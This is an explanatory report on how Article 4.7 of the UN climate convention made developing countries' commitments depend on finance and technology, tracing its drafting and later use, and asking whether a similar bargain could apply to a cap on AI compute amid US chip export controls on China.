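# Making Commitments Depend on Finance and Technology: From Article 4.7 of the UN Climate Convention to AI Chip Access

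## What does it mean to make a country's commitments depend on outside support?

Governments sometimes agree to limit an activity only if other governments help them do so with money, equipment or know-how. The best-known example is the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty on which later climate agreements build. Under Article 4.7, the extent to which developing countries carry out their commitments depends on the finance and technology that rich countries supply.

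The idea may also apply to artificial intelligence. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI computing power. A limit on that power would achieve little unless both countries took part. However, the United States bans the sale of its best AI chips to China, which cannot yet make chips as good.

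### The climate convention and its two groups of countries

Governments adopted the UNFCCC in 1992, and it came into force in 1994. Almost every state has joined. The convention aims to keep greenhouse gases in the atmosphere at a level that would prevent dangerous interference with the climate. It was easier to adopt because it had no binding emission targets and some of its wording was intentionally ambiguous, according to *Global Climate Change Governance*, a short history from the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

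The convention lists about forty industrialised countries in its Annex I, including the formerly communist states of Europe. These countries were to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. All other members are "non-Annex I" countries, a varied group that includes China, India, the Gulf oil exporters and the poorest states in Africa. Industrialised countries also agreed to give developing countries financial and other support for climate action.

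Poorer countries wanted their commitments to depend on outside support partly because industrialised countries had grown rich while producing most of the world's greenhouse gas emissions (about three-quarters of the historical total, even by the early 2000s). To countries that had yet to grow rich, a binding target looked like a cap on development. Outside support would ease that objection by letting them choose cleaner power stations without giving up growth.

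But members disagreed about why the rich should lead. IISD recounts that some pointed to historical responsibility and others to greater means. The reason matters because recipients can regard compensation for past harm as something they are owed, while givers may feel free to cut assistance that they provide because they can afford it, or to end it once the recipient has become richer. President George W. Bush, for his part, complained when he rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that set binding limits for industrialised countries alone, that countries like China would gain an unfair economic advantage because they had no duty to cut emissions.

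### What a conditional bargain has to settle

A conditional commitment is a promise whose performance depends on another party supplying something, either beforehand or at the same time. For example, a tenant might agree to repaint a flat if the landlord buys the paint. The tenant has made a real promise but has no duty to start painting until the paint arrives.

Even here, the landlord and tenant have to settle four things. The first is what the tenant promises, which could be to paint the whole flat by the end of the month or the hallway at some point. The second is what the landlord supplies, which could be a few tins of cheap emulsion or the price of a professional decorator. The third is who moves first. If the landlord pays only for a finished wall, a tenant without savings cannot start, and if the paint comes first, the landlord risks it ending up on someone else's walls. The fourth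 is what happens if either side defaults. A tenant who gets no paint is presumably free of the promise, but one who gets half of it might owe half the rooms, or none. A landlord who has supplied everything and seen no work done cannot always get the paint back.

States face the same four questions, but usually no court can enforce the answers, so default is a more serious concern between them. A supplying government can stop an annual payment or a service, but it cannot take back know-how that the other side's engineers have learned. The recipient, in turn, fears that it will accept a limit and reorganise its industry around foreign supplies, and that the supplier will then cut them off.

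### Compute, and what goes into it

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, and the leading seller is the American company Nvidia. Because these chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. They divide a chip's peak number of operations per second on short (8-bit) numbers by the figure for Nvidia's H100. The conversion is crude, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) acknowledges. It leaves out memory, for example. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, counts as roughly 0.15 of an H100 but may be better than an H100 at running trained models.

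High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. China produces little of it. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, has begun producing HBM3, a generation that South Korean suppliers first shipped in 2022, but manufacturing faults leave only a fifth of its output usable, the Hindustan Times reported in December 2026.

Chipmaking tools are the machines, design software and parts that a factory needs to produce advanced chips. Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, are the hardest to replace, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind. SMIC, the state-backed chipmaker that the Chinese technology company Huawei relies on for its AI processors, still cannot make the most advanced generation of chips. The Hindustan Times attributes much of this to the difficulty of obtaining high-end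 tools.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds a copy and has enough chips can run the model without the developer's permission. In the formal comparison of ways to release a model in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), nobody can recall copied weights, but a developer that keeps them on its own servers and sells access can monitor how customers use the model and cut them off. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everybody (Woodward and Rogoyski).

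A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on the compute that a country or developer may use or own. It might apply to a single training run or to a country's whole stock of chips. Compute caps exist only as proposals today, and no government has yet had to work out what it would want in return for accepting one. Export controls, however, are already in force. A government uses them to ban the sale of listed goods, software or services abroad, or to require a licence for it, and does not need the buyer's consent.

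### US chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, first targeted chipmaking equipment and individual companies, including Huawei in 2019. In October 2022 it extended its controls to all advanced chips above certain technical limits. Nvidia responded with two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the banned models but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them in a year.

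The rules of 17 October 2023 ended those sales. BIS presented them as reinforcing the 2022 controls on buying and manufacturing advanced chips. The rules also aimed to stop Chinese AI companies from ordering through overseas affiliates, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. Nvidia then designed the H20, and China bought about 1.5 million H20s before Washington required licences for that chip too, in April 2025. BIS had already added HBM and more chipmaking equipment to the controls on 2 December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

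In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy and began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* lists three conditions: exporters must show that the sales do not come at the expense of American buyers, Chinese customers must adopt procedures for complying with the export rules, and the chips must undergo independent testing in the United States. Sales also carry a 25 per cent tariff, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, stayed off limits. Congress, meanwhile, was showing more interest in restricting the rental of chips over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes this interest and the looser sales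 rules as together sending mixed signals about what Washington was trying to achieve. China has since in effect blocked imports of the H200.

Renting chips had become the obvious way around the controls. With "remote access", a customer uses chips in another company's data centre, and only data crosses a border. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that such a service fell outside its regulations because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. Many Chinese developers rented capacity in South-east Asia.

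BIS filed a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Its purpose, BIS (2026) announced, is to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent the restrictions on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) goes through the details:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
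- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. This is about 760 H100s, by the reckoning of ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, and so a very small cluster.
- Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, with an exception for qualifying buyers that have their headquarters in the United States.

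The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up worldwide tiers for chip sales and controlled some model weights. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

The new rule's effect is uncertain. ChinaTalk calls it a landmark but notes that it does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, that it exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems (such as software that ranks videos or products), and that BIS will judge applications case by case without stated criteria. The rule is also interim and open to public comment until January 2027.

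### Where China's compute comes from

Nobody outside China, and possibly nobody inside it, has an exact count. In an April 2026 ChinaTalk article, Aqib Zakaria made the most complete public attempt by adding up every channel he could find. For the smuggled and rented chips, he ran simulations that repeatedly drew values from plausible ranges for each unknown.

| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
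|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips, legally bought | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Foreign chips, smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Total | 2,800,000 | 1,800,000 to 4,800,000 |

The total comes to about an eighth of the world's AI compute. In a companion article that ChinaTalk ran the next day, Nick Corvino estimated how much computing Chinese AI services and training runs need and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because his figure depends on the assumption that a fifth of China's chips are busy at any given moment. The workloads themselves require only about 558,000 H100-equivalents. He considers anything between 10 and 30 per cent plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

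Estimates of smuggling vary too. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an allowance for undetected cases. Epoch AI puts the smuggled share at roughly a third of China's compute, about twice the share in Zakaria's table. Part of the difference arises because Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of the total. Without them, Zakaria's smuggled share rises to a quarter.

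By the autumn of 2026 the stock had grown and its mix had changed. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, estimates the current total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents and expects 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 per cent of it on American-designed chips, according to ServerNews. The Hindustan Times, citing the same institute, reports that rented chips make up nearly a quarter of today's supply and smuggled ones another fifth. In November ChinaTalk also lowered its estimate of the rented share, from more than a third to about a fifth. But it estimates the share at a third among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, and the November rule threatens this compute.

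Chinese factories cannot yet fill such a gap. Domestic companies will supply up to 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, including about a million made overseas, against demand of well over 5 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Chinese developers have also long relied on foreign hardware. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90 per cent had been trained on Western chips. This reliance may not last, as the bank UBS expects domestic chipmakers to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times.

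China's best AI models score about as well as American models did only six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which also says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. That ratio probably covers only training compute, as ServerNews reports, because Zakaria's April figures suggest the advantage in all compute could hardly exceed six to one. Either way, China is much shorter of chips than of engineers or ideas.

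China lacks the best AI chips for a different reason from the one that kept clean technology out of poorer countries in 1992. Cost was the main obstacle then, and rich countries were expected to pay. Today American companies would gladly sell China their best chips, but their government stops them. Washington could offer access at little expense to its treasury, but it would give up an advantage over a rival. Beijing would have to accept a ceiling on a technology in which it is trying to catch up. Would a country that is behind in AI accept limits on its compute only if others gave it what it lacks?

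## What does Article 4.7 say, and is it a legal condition?

Article 4.7 is a single 64-word sentence. It appears among the members' commitments in Article 4, which gives it more legal weight than it would have in the preamble. United Nations University's *The climate change convention* reproduces the text and includes a short history of the talks.

### The sentence, phrase by phrase

Article 4.7 begins "The extent to which developing country Parties will effectively implement their commitments", where "Parties" are the states that have joined the treaty. "Extent" makes implementation a matter of degree. A country may carry out most of what it promised or only a little, and the clause sets no minimum. "Effectively" presumably rules out a climate programme that is adopted but never carried out.

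Article 4.7 says that how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on the effective implementation by developed country Parties" of their commitments on finance and technology. Most duties in Article 4 use "shall", the usual treaty word for an obligation. Article 4.7 uses "will", which can express either a promise or a prediction, and this ambiguity causes much of the difficulty in interpreting the clause. Developed countries' implementation must also be "effective", so a pledge that is never paid does not count.

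The only developed-country commitments that Article 4.7 refers to are those "related to financial resources and transfer of technology". If a rich country pays its share but lets its own emissions grow, developing countries cannot invoke Article 4.7 against it.

The last part adds that implementation "will take fully into account" that development and the eradication of poverty are the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries. This applies even when support is provided, so a country that had received all the money it was due could still argue that a climate measure had to wait until its villages had electricity.

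### What each side has promised

Article 4.1 sets out developing countries' main commitments, which they share with all other members. They must compile national inventories of the greenhouse gases emitted and of those absorbed by forests and other "sinks". They must also draw up programmes of measures to limit emissions and adapt to climate change, and cooperate on cleaner technology, research and public education. Article 12.1 specifies what they must report to the Conference of the Parties, the members' regular meeting.

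None of these duties caps a developing country's emissions, because the aim of returning to 1990 levels, in Article 4.2, applies only to Annex I countries. So Article 4.7 has never made an emissions cap depend on outside support. A compute cap would be a much heavier commitment than the duty to compile an emissions inventory.

The support comes under four provisions. Article 4.3 requires the countries in Annex II, a shorter list of wealthy members that leaves out the formerly communist states, to provide money. Article 4.4 requires the same countries to help especially vulnerable developing countries pay for adaptation.

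Article 4.5 requires Annex II countries to "take all practicable steps to promote, facilitate and finance, as appropriate" the transfer of clean technologies and know-how, or access to them, and to help developing countries build up their own technologies. The words "practicable" and "as appropriate" give governments wide discretion. Private companies own much of the technology, and governments can subsidise its sale more easily than they can order it.

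Article 11 sets up a financial mechanism that makes grants or cheap loans under the guidance of the Conference of the Parties. For the time being, governments have assigned this job to the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that the World Bank runs jointly with two UN agencies. Member governments and the fund are supposed to work out how much money the convention needs, but neither Article 4 nor Article 11 contains a figure.

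### Full costs and incremental costs

Article 4.3 requires rich countries to pay the "agreed full costs" of the reports under Article 12.1. For measures under Article 4.1, such as cleaner power stations, they must pay the "agreed full incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of the cleaner option over the one the recipient country would otherwise have chosen.

The difference comes from what the country would have done without the treaty. A poor country probably has little use of its own for a greenhouse gas inventory, so if the inventory costs $400,000 (an invented figure), donors owe the whole $400,000. But the country needs electricity and would have paid for a power station anyway.

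Suppose that it needs 100 GWh, which is 100 million kilowatt-hours. The prices below are illustrative.

| Option | Cost per kWh | Cost of 100 GWh |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | 7 cents | $7 million |
| Coal | 5 cents | $5 million |
| Incremental cost | 2 cents | $2 million |

The country pays the $5 million that coal would have cost, and donors pay the remaining $2 million. This leaves the country no richer than if it had chosen coal, so the formula removes an objection to wind but gives the country no reason to hurry.

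The result depends heavily on the assumption about coal. If the country would otherwise have built a gas plant at 6 cents, the incremental cost falls to $1 million. The recipient therefore has a reason to describe its plans as dirtier than they are, and the donor has a reason to describe them as cleaner. If wind power fell to 5 cents, donors would owe nothing, even though the country might still struggle to borrow money for the wind farm.

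The word "agreed" also limits what donors owe under Article 4.3. The two sides must agree on the cost, and the developing country and the funding institution must also agree on the measure itself. A donor that pays all the agreed costs has met this part of Article 4.3, even if the institution has approved only three projects. This weakens Article 4.7 too, because a country whose wind farm the institution rejected cannot easily show that anybody broke a promise.

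### How negotiators arrived at the wording

The UN General Assembly set up a negotiating committee in December 1990, and talks began the following February. Governments wanted a treaty they could sign at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. They adopted the text on 9 May 1992, according to the *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC*, a handbook from the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED).

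The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee for a Framework Convention on Climate Change's *Consolidated Working Document* (1991), dated 19 December, near the end of a session in Geneva, contains an earlier version of the clause. It begins "Compliance with this Convention by developing country Parties will be dependent upon" and then refers to the convention's provisions on money and technology. The draft is full of square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators had not agreed on, but this sentence, unlike most of those around it, had no rival version. Governments had already accepted a similar clause in 1990, when they amended the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

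The wording still changed before May. The December sentence used "compliance", which is a legal term. Read literally, it meant that whether a developing country was in breach would depend on the support it had received. The final clause refers instead to the "extent" of implementation, which is vaguer. But it names developed countries as the ones who must perform, whereas the December draft referred only to the convention's provisions. The passage on poverty is also new to the sentence.

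The neighbouring paragraphs show more of the bargaining:

| Matter | Options in December 1991 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to pay | "shall commit" adequate and additional money, or provide it "on a voluntary basis" | "shall provide" new and additional money, with no amount |
| Incremental costs | "full" or "agreed" | "agreed full" |
| Technology transfer | "ensure", "facilitate" or "promote" | "promote, facilitate and finance, as appropriate" |
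| Terms of transfer | "fair and most favourable", or "preferential, concessional and non-commercial" | No terms in Article 4.5 |
| Patents | No non-compliance procedure against a developing country that cannot get the patented technology it needs, or a general rule that patents must not be a barrier to compliance | Neither |
| Channel for the money | A separate climate fund, or a trust fund under the GEF | One or more existing institutions |

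The draft does not identify which governments proposed each option. The options that promise firm payments and technology on easy terms suited developing countries, which negotiate at the UN as the Group of 77 and China, while the voluntary options suited the countries that would have to pay. But linking governments to options in this way is an inference from their interests. The draft alone cannot show, for example, that the United States proposed the words "on a voluntary basis".

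American resistance to emissions targets is better documented. The European Community, Japan and most other countries wanted industrialised countries to commit to the 1990 target. The United States opposed this, and the target became a voluntary goal, according to United Nations University. Some options in the December draft went further, including a 25 per cent cut by 2010, but none survived.

Developing countries thus secured a duty on rich countries to pay, expressed by the word "shall", and a clause linking their own performance to that duty. Rich countries avoided naming an amount and kept a say over which costs counted. They also avoided a separate fund with an agreed scale of contributions, against which any arrears could have been measured. It was a reasonable compromise for a treaty that had to be ready by June, but it left open what would happen if the money did not come.

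### Excuse, forecast or principle?

A developing country that has received much less support than it needed and has not carried out its programme might argue that Article 4.7 excuses it. On that reading, the clause is a legal condition, like the one in the tenant's promise to paint, and the country owes nothing until the support arrives.

The words "will depend on" are a natural way to state a condition, but the negotiators wrote a clearer one in Article 12.5. It gives most developing countries three years to submit their first report, and the three years can run from when funding becomes available. This links a particular duty to a particular payment, and anyone can check whether the payment has arrived. Article 4.7 contains no such link and no payment that can be checked in this way. If donors supply half the money for a wind farm, a country might build half the turbines, but it is unclear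 what half of a national climate programme would be.

The patent option of December 1991 would also have been clearer, since it would have barred proceedings against a developing country in stated circumstances, but negotiators left it out. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main code on how treaties work, interpreters may use drafting history to confirm a meaning or resolve an ambiguity. Here the omission counts against reading Article 4.7 as a full excuse, though not conclusively, because governments may have objected to the part about patents rather than to the excuse.

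Article 4.7 seems to do more than state the fact that poor countries without money will not do much about climate change. Reading it as only a statement of fact would explain why the negotiators chose "will" and "extent". But that reading would make the clause nearly useless, and interpreters usually assume that governments meant each clause of a treaty to have some effect. It also does not fit the end of Article 4.7, because a promise to "take fully into account" the priority of fighting poverty is an instruction about how to apply the convention rather than a forecast.

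More plausibly, the clause states a political principle about who should bear the burden. It would then guide negotiators when they set new commitments, and might influence how lawyers interpret old ones, without excusing any particular failure. The convention's broader principle is that all countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities". Rajamani (2015), in *Differentiation in a 2015 Climate Agreement*, explains that this principle requires some effort from every state and permits treating states differently, but that governments disagree about the rest of its content and its legal status. She adds that governments arguably must interpret their existing obligations in line with it. The same could be true of Article 4.7.

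Rajamani also suggests that an agreement could include an explicit condition, letting countries take on particular commitments "as and when certain conditions, such as provision of assistance, are met". A country that got no assistance would then have no commitment. Members of the climate convention, however, took on the Article 4.1 commitments when they joined, and Article 4.7 concerns only how far they carry them out. This makes it harder for them to use a lack of assistance as an excuse for not meeting those commitments.

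### What the law on breach of treaty allows

If Article 4.7 is not an excuse, a developing country could fall back on the general rules about breach in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention. These allow a response only to a "material" breach, which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision that is essential to its object or purpose. For a treaty with many members, Article 60 offers three responses:

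- The other members can suspend or end the treaty by unanimous agreement, either for everybody or only in their relations with the defaulting state.
- A state that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulting state.
- Any other member can suspend its own performance if the treaty is of a kind in which one state's breach radically changes everyone's position. Disarmament is the usual example, because one state's rearmament makes it dangerous for the others to stay disarmed.

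None of this helps much with a shortage of climate finance. The developing country would first have to prove a breach, which is difficult when the treaty sets no amount. If it then claimed to be specially affected, it could suspend its duties only towards the donor that had failed to pay, but it cannot withhold a published emissions inventory from a single government. One donor's failure to pay also hardly changes the position of every other member, whereas a secret missile programme might do so under a disarmament treaty. A compute cap would be much closer to the disarmament case, because a rival that broke it could pull ahead while the others complied.

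Many national legal systems also let one side of a contract withhold performance while the other is in default. It is unclear whether states have the same right. Greece invoked this right against Macedonia in a case the International Court of Justice decided in 2011. The Court found that Greece had not met the conditions it had itself proposed for using the right, so it did not decide whether the right exists in international law.

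If Article 4.7 were a legal condition, a developing country could scale back its efforts in proportion to the shortfall in support, without proving a material breach or asking for anyone's consent. Article 60 leaves room for this, since it does not override a treaty's own provisions on breach. But Article 4.7 does not mention breach, suspension or a procedure for deciding whether support has been adequate, and governments would need to agree on these for the condition to work.

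### The International Court of Justice opinion of July 2025

On 23 July 2025, at the General Assembly's request, the Court gave an advisory opinion on states' legal obligations concerning climate change. Such opinions carry considerable authority but are not binding.

The Court held that Article 4.1 creates legally binding obligations for all members, relying partly on the word "shall" and partly on developing countries' practice of submitting regular reports. In describing the convention's duties, it did not make Article 4.1 subject to Article 4.7. This counts against reading Article 4.7 as an excuse for developing countries that don't receive the money, but does not rule it out, because a promise can be both binding and conditional. The reports are also weak evidence that developing countries would owe them without the money, because rich countries have a duty to pay for them in full.

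The Court says little about Article 4.7 in this part of the opinion. It included the article in a list of provisions that put the duty to cooperate into practice. When it later identified the paragraphs that give that duty "precise content and scope", it named Articles 4.3 to 4.5 and several parts of Article 4.1, but not Article 4.7. The Court seems to have treated Article 4.7 more as a principle than as an enforceable condition.

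Another part of the opinion may be more useful to a developing country. The Court distinguished obligations of result, which require a state to bring about a particular outcome, from obligations of conduct, which require its best efforts. Compiling an inventory and publishing a national programme are obligations of result. Cooperating on technology is an obligation of conduct, which a state violates only by failing to use all the means at its disposal.

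What counts as best efforts depends on a state's capabilities. A government without money or equipment is required to do less, and it must do more once help arrives. This is close to what Article 4.7 describes, and the government does not need to plead an excuse. The argument does not work for inventories and other reports, but donors must meet the full cost of those duties.

The Court read Article 9 of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which each country sets its own climate targets, as a binding duty on developed countries to provide money. It also described Article 9 as restating the duty in Article 4.3 of the convention. The Paris Agreement does not specify an amount, but the Court concluded that the level must be enough to achieve the agreement's goals, above all limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Factors for judging the level include how much developed countries can afford and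 how much developing countries need.

The duties on technology are looser. Members of the Paris Agreement must strengthen their cooperation, and developing countries must receive financial support for developing and acquiring technology. The Court left states free to choose how they cooperate, as long as they act diligently and in good faith. The adequacy of existing transfers of money and technology has to be judged case by case, which gives governments little guidance on whether their donors are currently in default.

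*Who Pays*, an article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog, argues that the Court's remarks on finance should have been the starting point for a proper legal analysis of the subject. Still, Bansard, who leads a team at the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on UN environmental talks, noted that governments seeking closer scrutiny of rich countries' payments might cite the opinion in negotiations.

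The opinion therefore strengthens the claim that rich countries must provide support, but adds little to the claim that other countries may stop meeting their commitments when support falls short. A donor that fails to pay may be responsible for the breach, but the paragraphs on finance and technology do not suggest that this releases the recipient from its commitments.

The Court also addressed who counts as a developing country, placing states on a spectrum from the most developed to the least developed. In between are countries that "have progressed considerably in their development" since 1992, some of which now emit a great deal and have the means to cut emissions. The Court added that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static". China fits the description of the countries in between, though the Court did not name it in these passages.

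Judge Xue Hanqin of China wrote a separate opinion defending the distinction between developed and developing countries. She called it "a crucial factor" for meaningful participation in the global response, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *The Advisory Opinion on Climate Protection and the Global North-South Divide*. China's foreign ministry welcomed the ruling without such reservations. A day later, its spokesman said that the opinion reflected the long-held positions of most developing countries, "including China", as AFP's *China hails 'positive' ICJ ruling on climate reparations* (2025) reported. But as a country becomes more capable, it gets harder to argue that its performance depends on finance from other countries.

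## How did later climate agreements use the condition, and did China rely on it?

Governments have never amended Article 4.7, but in almost every major climate agreement since 1992 they have reworked the link between what developing countries do and the support they receive. At first, everything developing countries had promised was to depend on help from richer countries. By 2015, the link mostly concerned how much more they could do with more help.

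### Berlin and Kyoto

In 1995, at their first conference, in Berlin, the convention's members decided that industrialised countries' aim of returning to 1990 emission levels was inadequate, and they opened talks on stronger commitments. Their decision, the Berlin Mandate, ruled out new commitments for developing countries, which would only reaffirm their existing duties and keep carrying them out, taking into account Article 4.7 and the paragraphs on money and technology. This left the link between those duties and support from richer countries unchanged.

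Developing countries soon used the condition to argue against new commitments, although Article 4.7 covers only commitments that a country has already made. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (1996) reported that, at a negotiating session in December 1996, the Group of 77 and China stressed Articles 4.3 and 4.7, and Thailand opposed new commitments because the industrialised countries had not fulfilled their own. The United States wanted future steps to include every country and proposed a "graduation mechanism" for moving countries between the convention's lists, but the Kyoto Protocol did not include one.

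Article 10 of the Kyoto Protocol repeats the Berlin formula, again citing Article 4.7, and Article 11 covers finance. According to Depledge's eyewitness account, *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (2000), Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the talks, put the finance article straight after the one on developing countries' duties to show that they were related.

Industrialised countries then used the link themselves. In the final session, the Group of 77 and China asked to delete a paragraph on national climate programmes. Canada, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Britain and the United States replied that the finance article would then have to go too, since it would have no substance left. Estrada asked the group's Tanzanian chairman what he should do. "We expect you to use your gavel," the chairman answered, and Estrada gavelled through a compromise that the group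 had just rejected. The compromise said that national programmes "would", rather than the firmer "shall", cover certain broad areas.

### Bali, Copenhagen and Cancun

Ten years later, industrialised countries wanted developing countries to take on more of the burden. *The Paris Agreement* (Wewerinke-Singh and Doebbler, 2016) describes the Bali Action Plan of 2007 as the first move in this direction. The plan opened talks on "nationally appropriate mitigation actions" (steps to limit emissions) by developing countries, "supported and enabled by technology, financing and capacity-building".

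This wording tied support to particular actions, not just to the convention as a whole, so a donor could in principle pay for a named project and check the result. But "supported and enabled" leaves open whether a country has to act when no support comes. According to the UNFCCC's *Compilation of information on nationally appropriate mitigation actions* (2011), Botswana took the phrase as a condition, telling the convention's secretariat that carrying out its actions was conditional on support "in line with" the Bali plan.

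The Copenhagen conference of December 2009 was supposed to turn the Bali plan into an agreement. Instead, leaders of about 26 countries, including China and India, drafted a three-page Copenhagen Accord, and the full conference only "took note" of it (Raman 2010, *China and India inform UNFCCC on mitigation actions*). Unlike Article 4.3, the Accord specified amounts of money. Developed countries promised nearly $30 billion for 2010 to 2012 and set a goal of mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020.

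Developed countries also attached a condition of their own. They offered the $100 billion "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation", so finance now depended on developing countries' actions, which already depended on finance. Neither side had to go first, and each could blame the other for a delay. The Accord also required closer checks on actions that received foreign support. These would undergo international verification, while governments would check their own unsupported actions and report on them, subject to "international consultations and analysis".

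A year later in Cancun, governments adopted most of this as a formal decision. The UNFCCC's *Negotiating text* (2010) records the very different ideas they had brought. In one bracketed passage, developing countries' contribution to a global emissions goal "will depend" on money and technology from the industrialised countries, which should pay a fixed percentage of national income and accept compulsory licensing of climate technology. (Under compulsory licensing, a government lets others use a patented invention without the owner's consent, usually for a fee.) A rival passage would have required every country to act on the same terms as Annex I countries once it had a similar capacity to act.

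Governments dropped both passages and kept a milder one, in which developing countries were already contributing to the global effort and could "enhance" their actions depending on the support they received. Under this wording, only the additional effort depended on support.

### The Paris draft and the final text

In Durban in 2011, governments agreed to negotiate a new treaty "applicable to all Parties", and two years later they decided that each country would write its own pledge. Wewerinke-Singh and Doebbler note that developed countries wanted the pledges to focus on emissions, but most developing countries wanted them to cover finance and technology too.

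Some governments still hoped to put the 1992 condition into the Paris Agreement. OKFN Labs (2015) published the last drafts side by side. In the draft of 4 December 2015, the article on general obligations contained a near copy of Article 4.7, in brackets, and the only alternative was to have no text. The UNFCCC's *Draft Agreement 9 Dec 2015* (2015) kept the copy and added an alternative under which developing countries' efforts "will depend on the extent of support they receive".

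The new wording resembles the old clause but refers only to what developing countries receive, not to whether developed countries have kept their promises, so a loan from China to Kenya would count. Governments adopted neither version on 12 December.

| | Draft of 9 December | Adopted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What depends on support | Developing countries' efforts, or how far they implement the agreement | Nothing expressly, but more support "will allow for higher ambition" (Article 4.5) |
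| Who provides it | Developed countries, in two of the three options in the article on emissions | Article 4.5 names nobody, but Article 9 requires developed countries to provide money |
| How much | The agreed full costs, in one option | No amount and no share of costs |

Article 4.5 of the Paris Agreement says that support "shall" be provided to developing countries, which is stronger than one draft option that would only have made them "eligible" for it. Each country must still prepare a pledge every five years and pursue measures aimed at achieving it, whether or not it receives that support. Article 4.7 of the 1992 convention remains in force alongside the Paris Agreement, but a government that wants a firm condition now has to write it into its own pledge.

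### Countries that made their pledges conditional

Many governments had started doing this after Copenhagen. The UNFCCC compilation shows how differently they went about it.

| Country | Offer | Role of foreign support |
|---|---|---|
| Colombia | At least 77 per cent of installed energy capacity from renewable sources by 2020 | None needed |
| Colombia | No deforestation in its part of the Amazon by 2020 | Needed |
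| Costa Rica | A path to carbon neutrality, at an extra cost of about 1 per cent of GDP a year | All of it contingent on support |
| Bhutan | Emissions never higher than the country can absorb | Needed, but Bhutan made the commitment first |
| Brazil | Emissions 36 to 39 per cent below the projected level in 2020 | No explicit condition, but a reference to Article 4.7 |

Colombia's method is the easiest to check because it separated what it would do with its own resources from what it would do only with help. Norway, Germany and Britain helped pay to protect its Amazon forest, but Colombia still lost more than 100,000 hectares of it in 2020, according to its government. Colombia had not stated in its offer how much money it would need, so it is still hard to tell whether the funding was too small or the policy failed.

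Pledges under the Paris Agreement often contain two targets, one of which depends on international support. In 2022 Indonesia promised to cut its 2030 emissions to about 32 per cent below their projected level by its own efforts, and to about 43 per cent below with international support. The same year, a group of governments led by the United States and Japan offered $20 billion to help Indonesia move away from coal power. The United States withdrew from the arrangement in March 2025.

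Conditions of this kind are common. Two-thirds of the new pledges in the UN's October 2025 review of 64 countries had conditional elements. About half of the countries estimated their financial needs, which totaled $1.97 trillion, and they expected at least $1.07 trillion of this to come from abroad.

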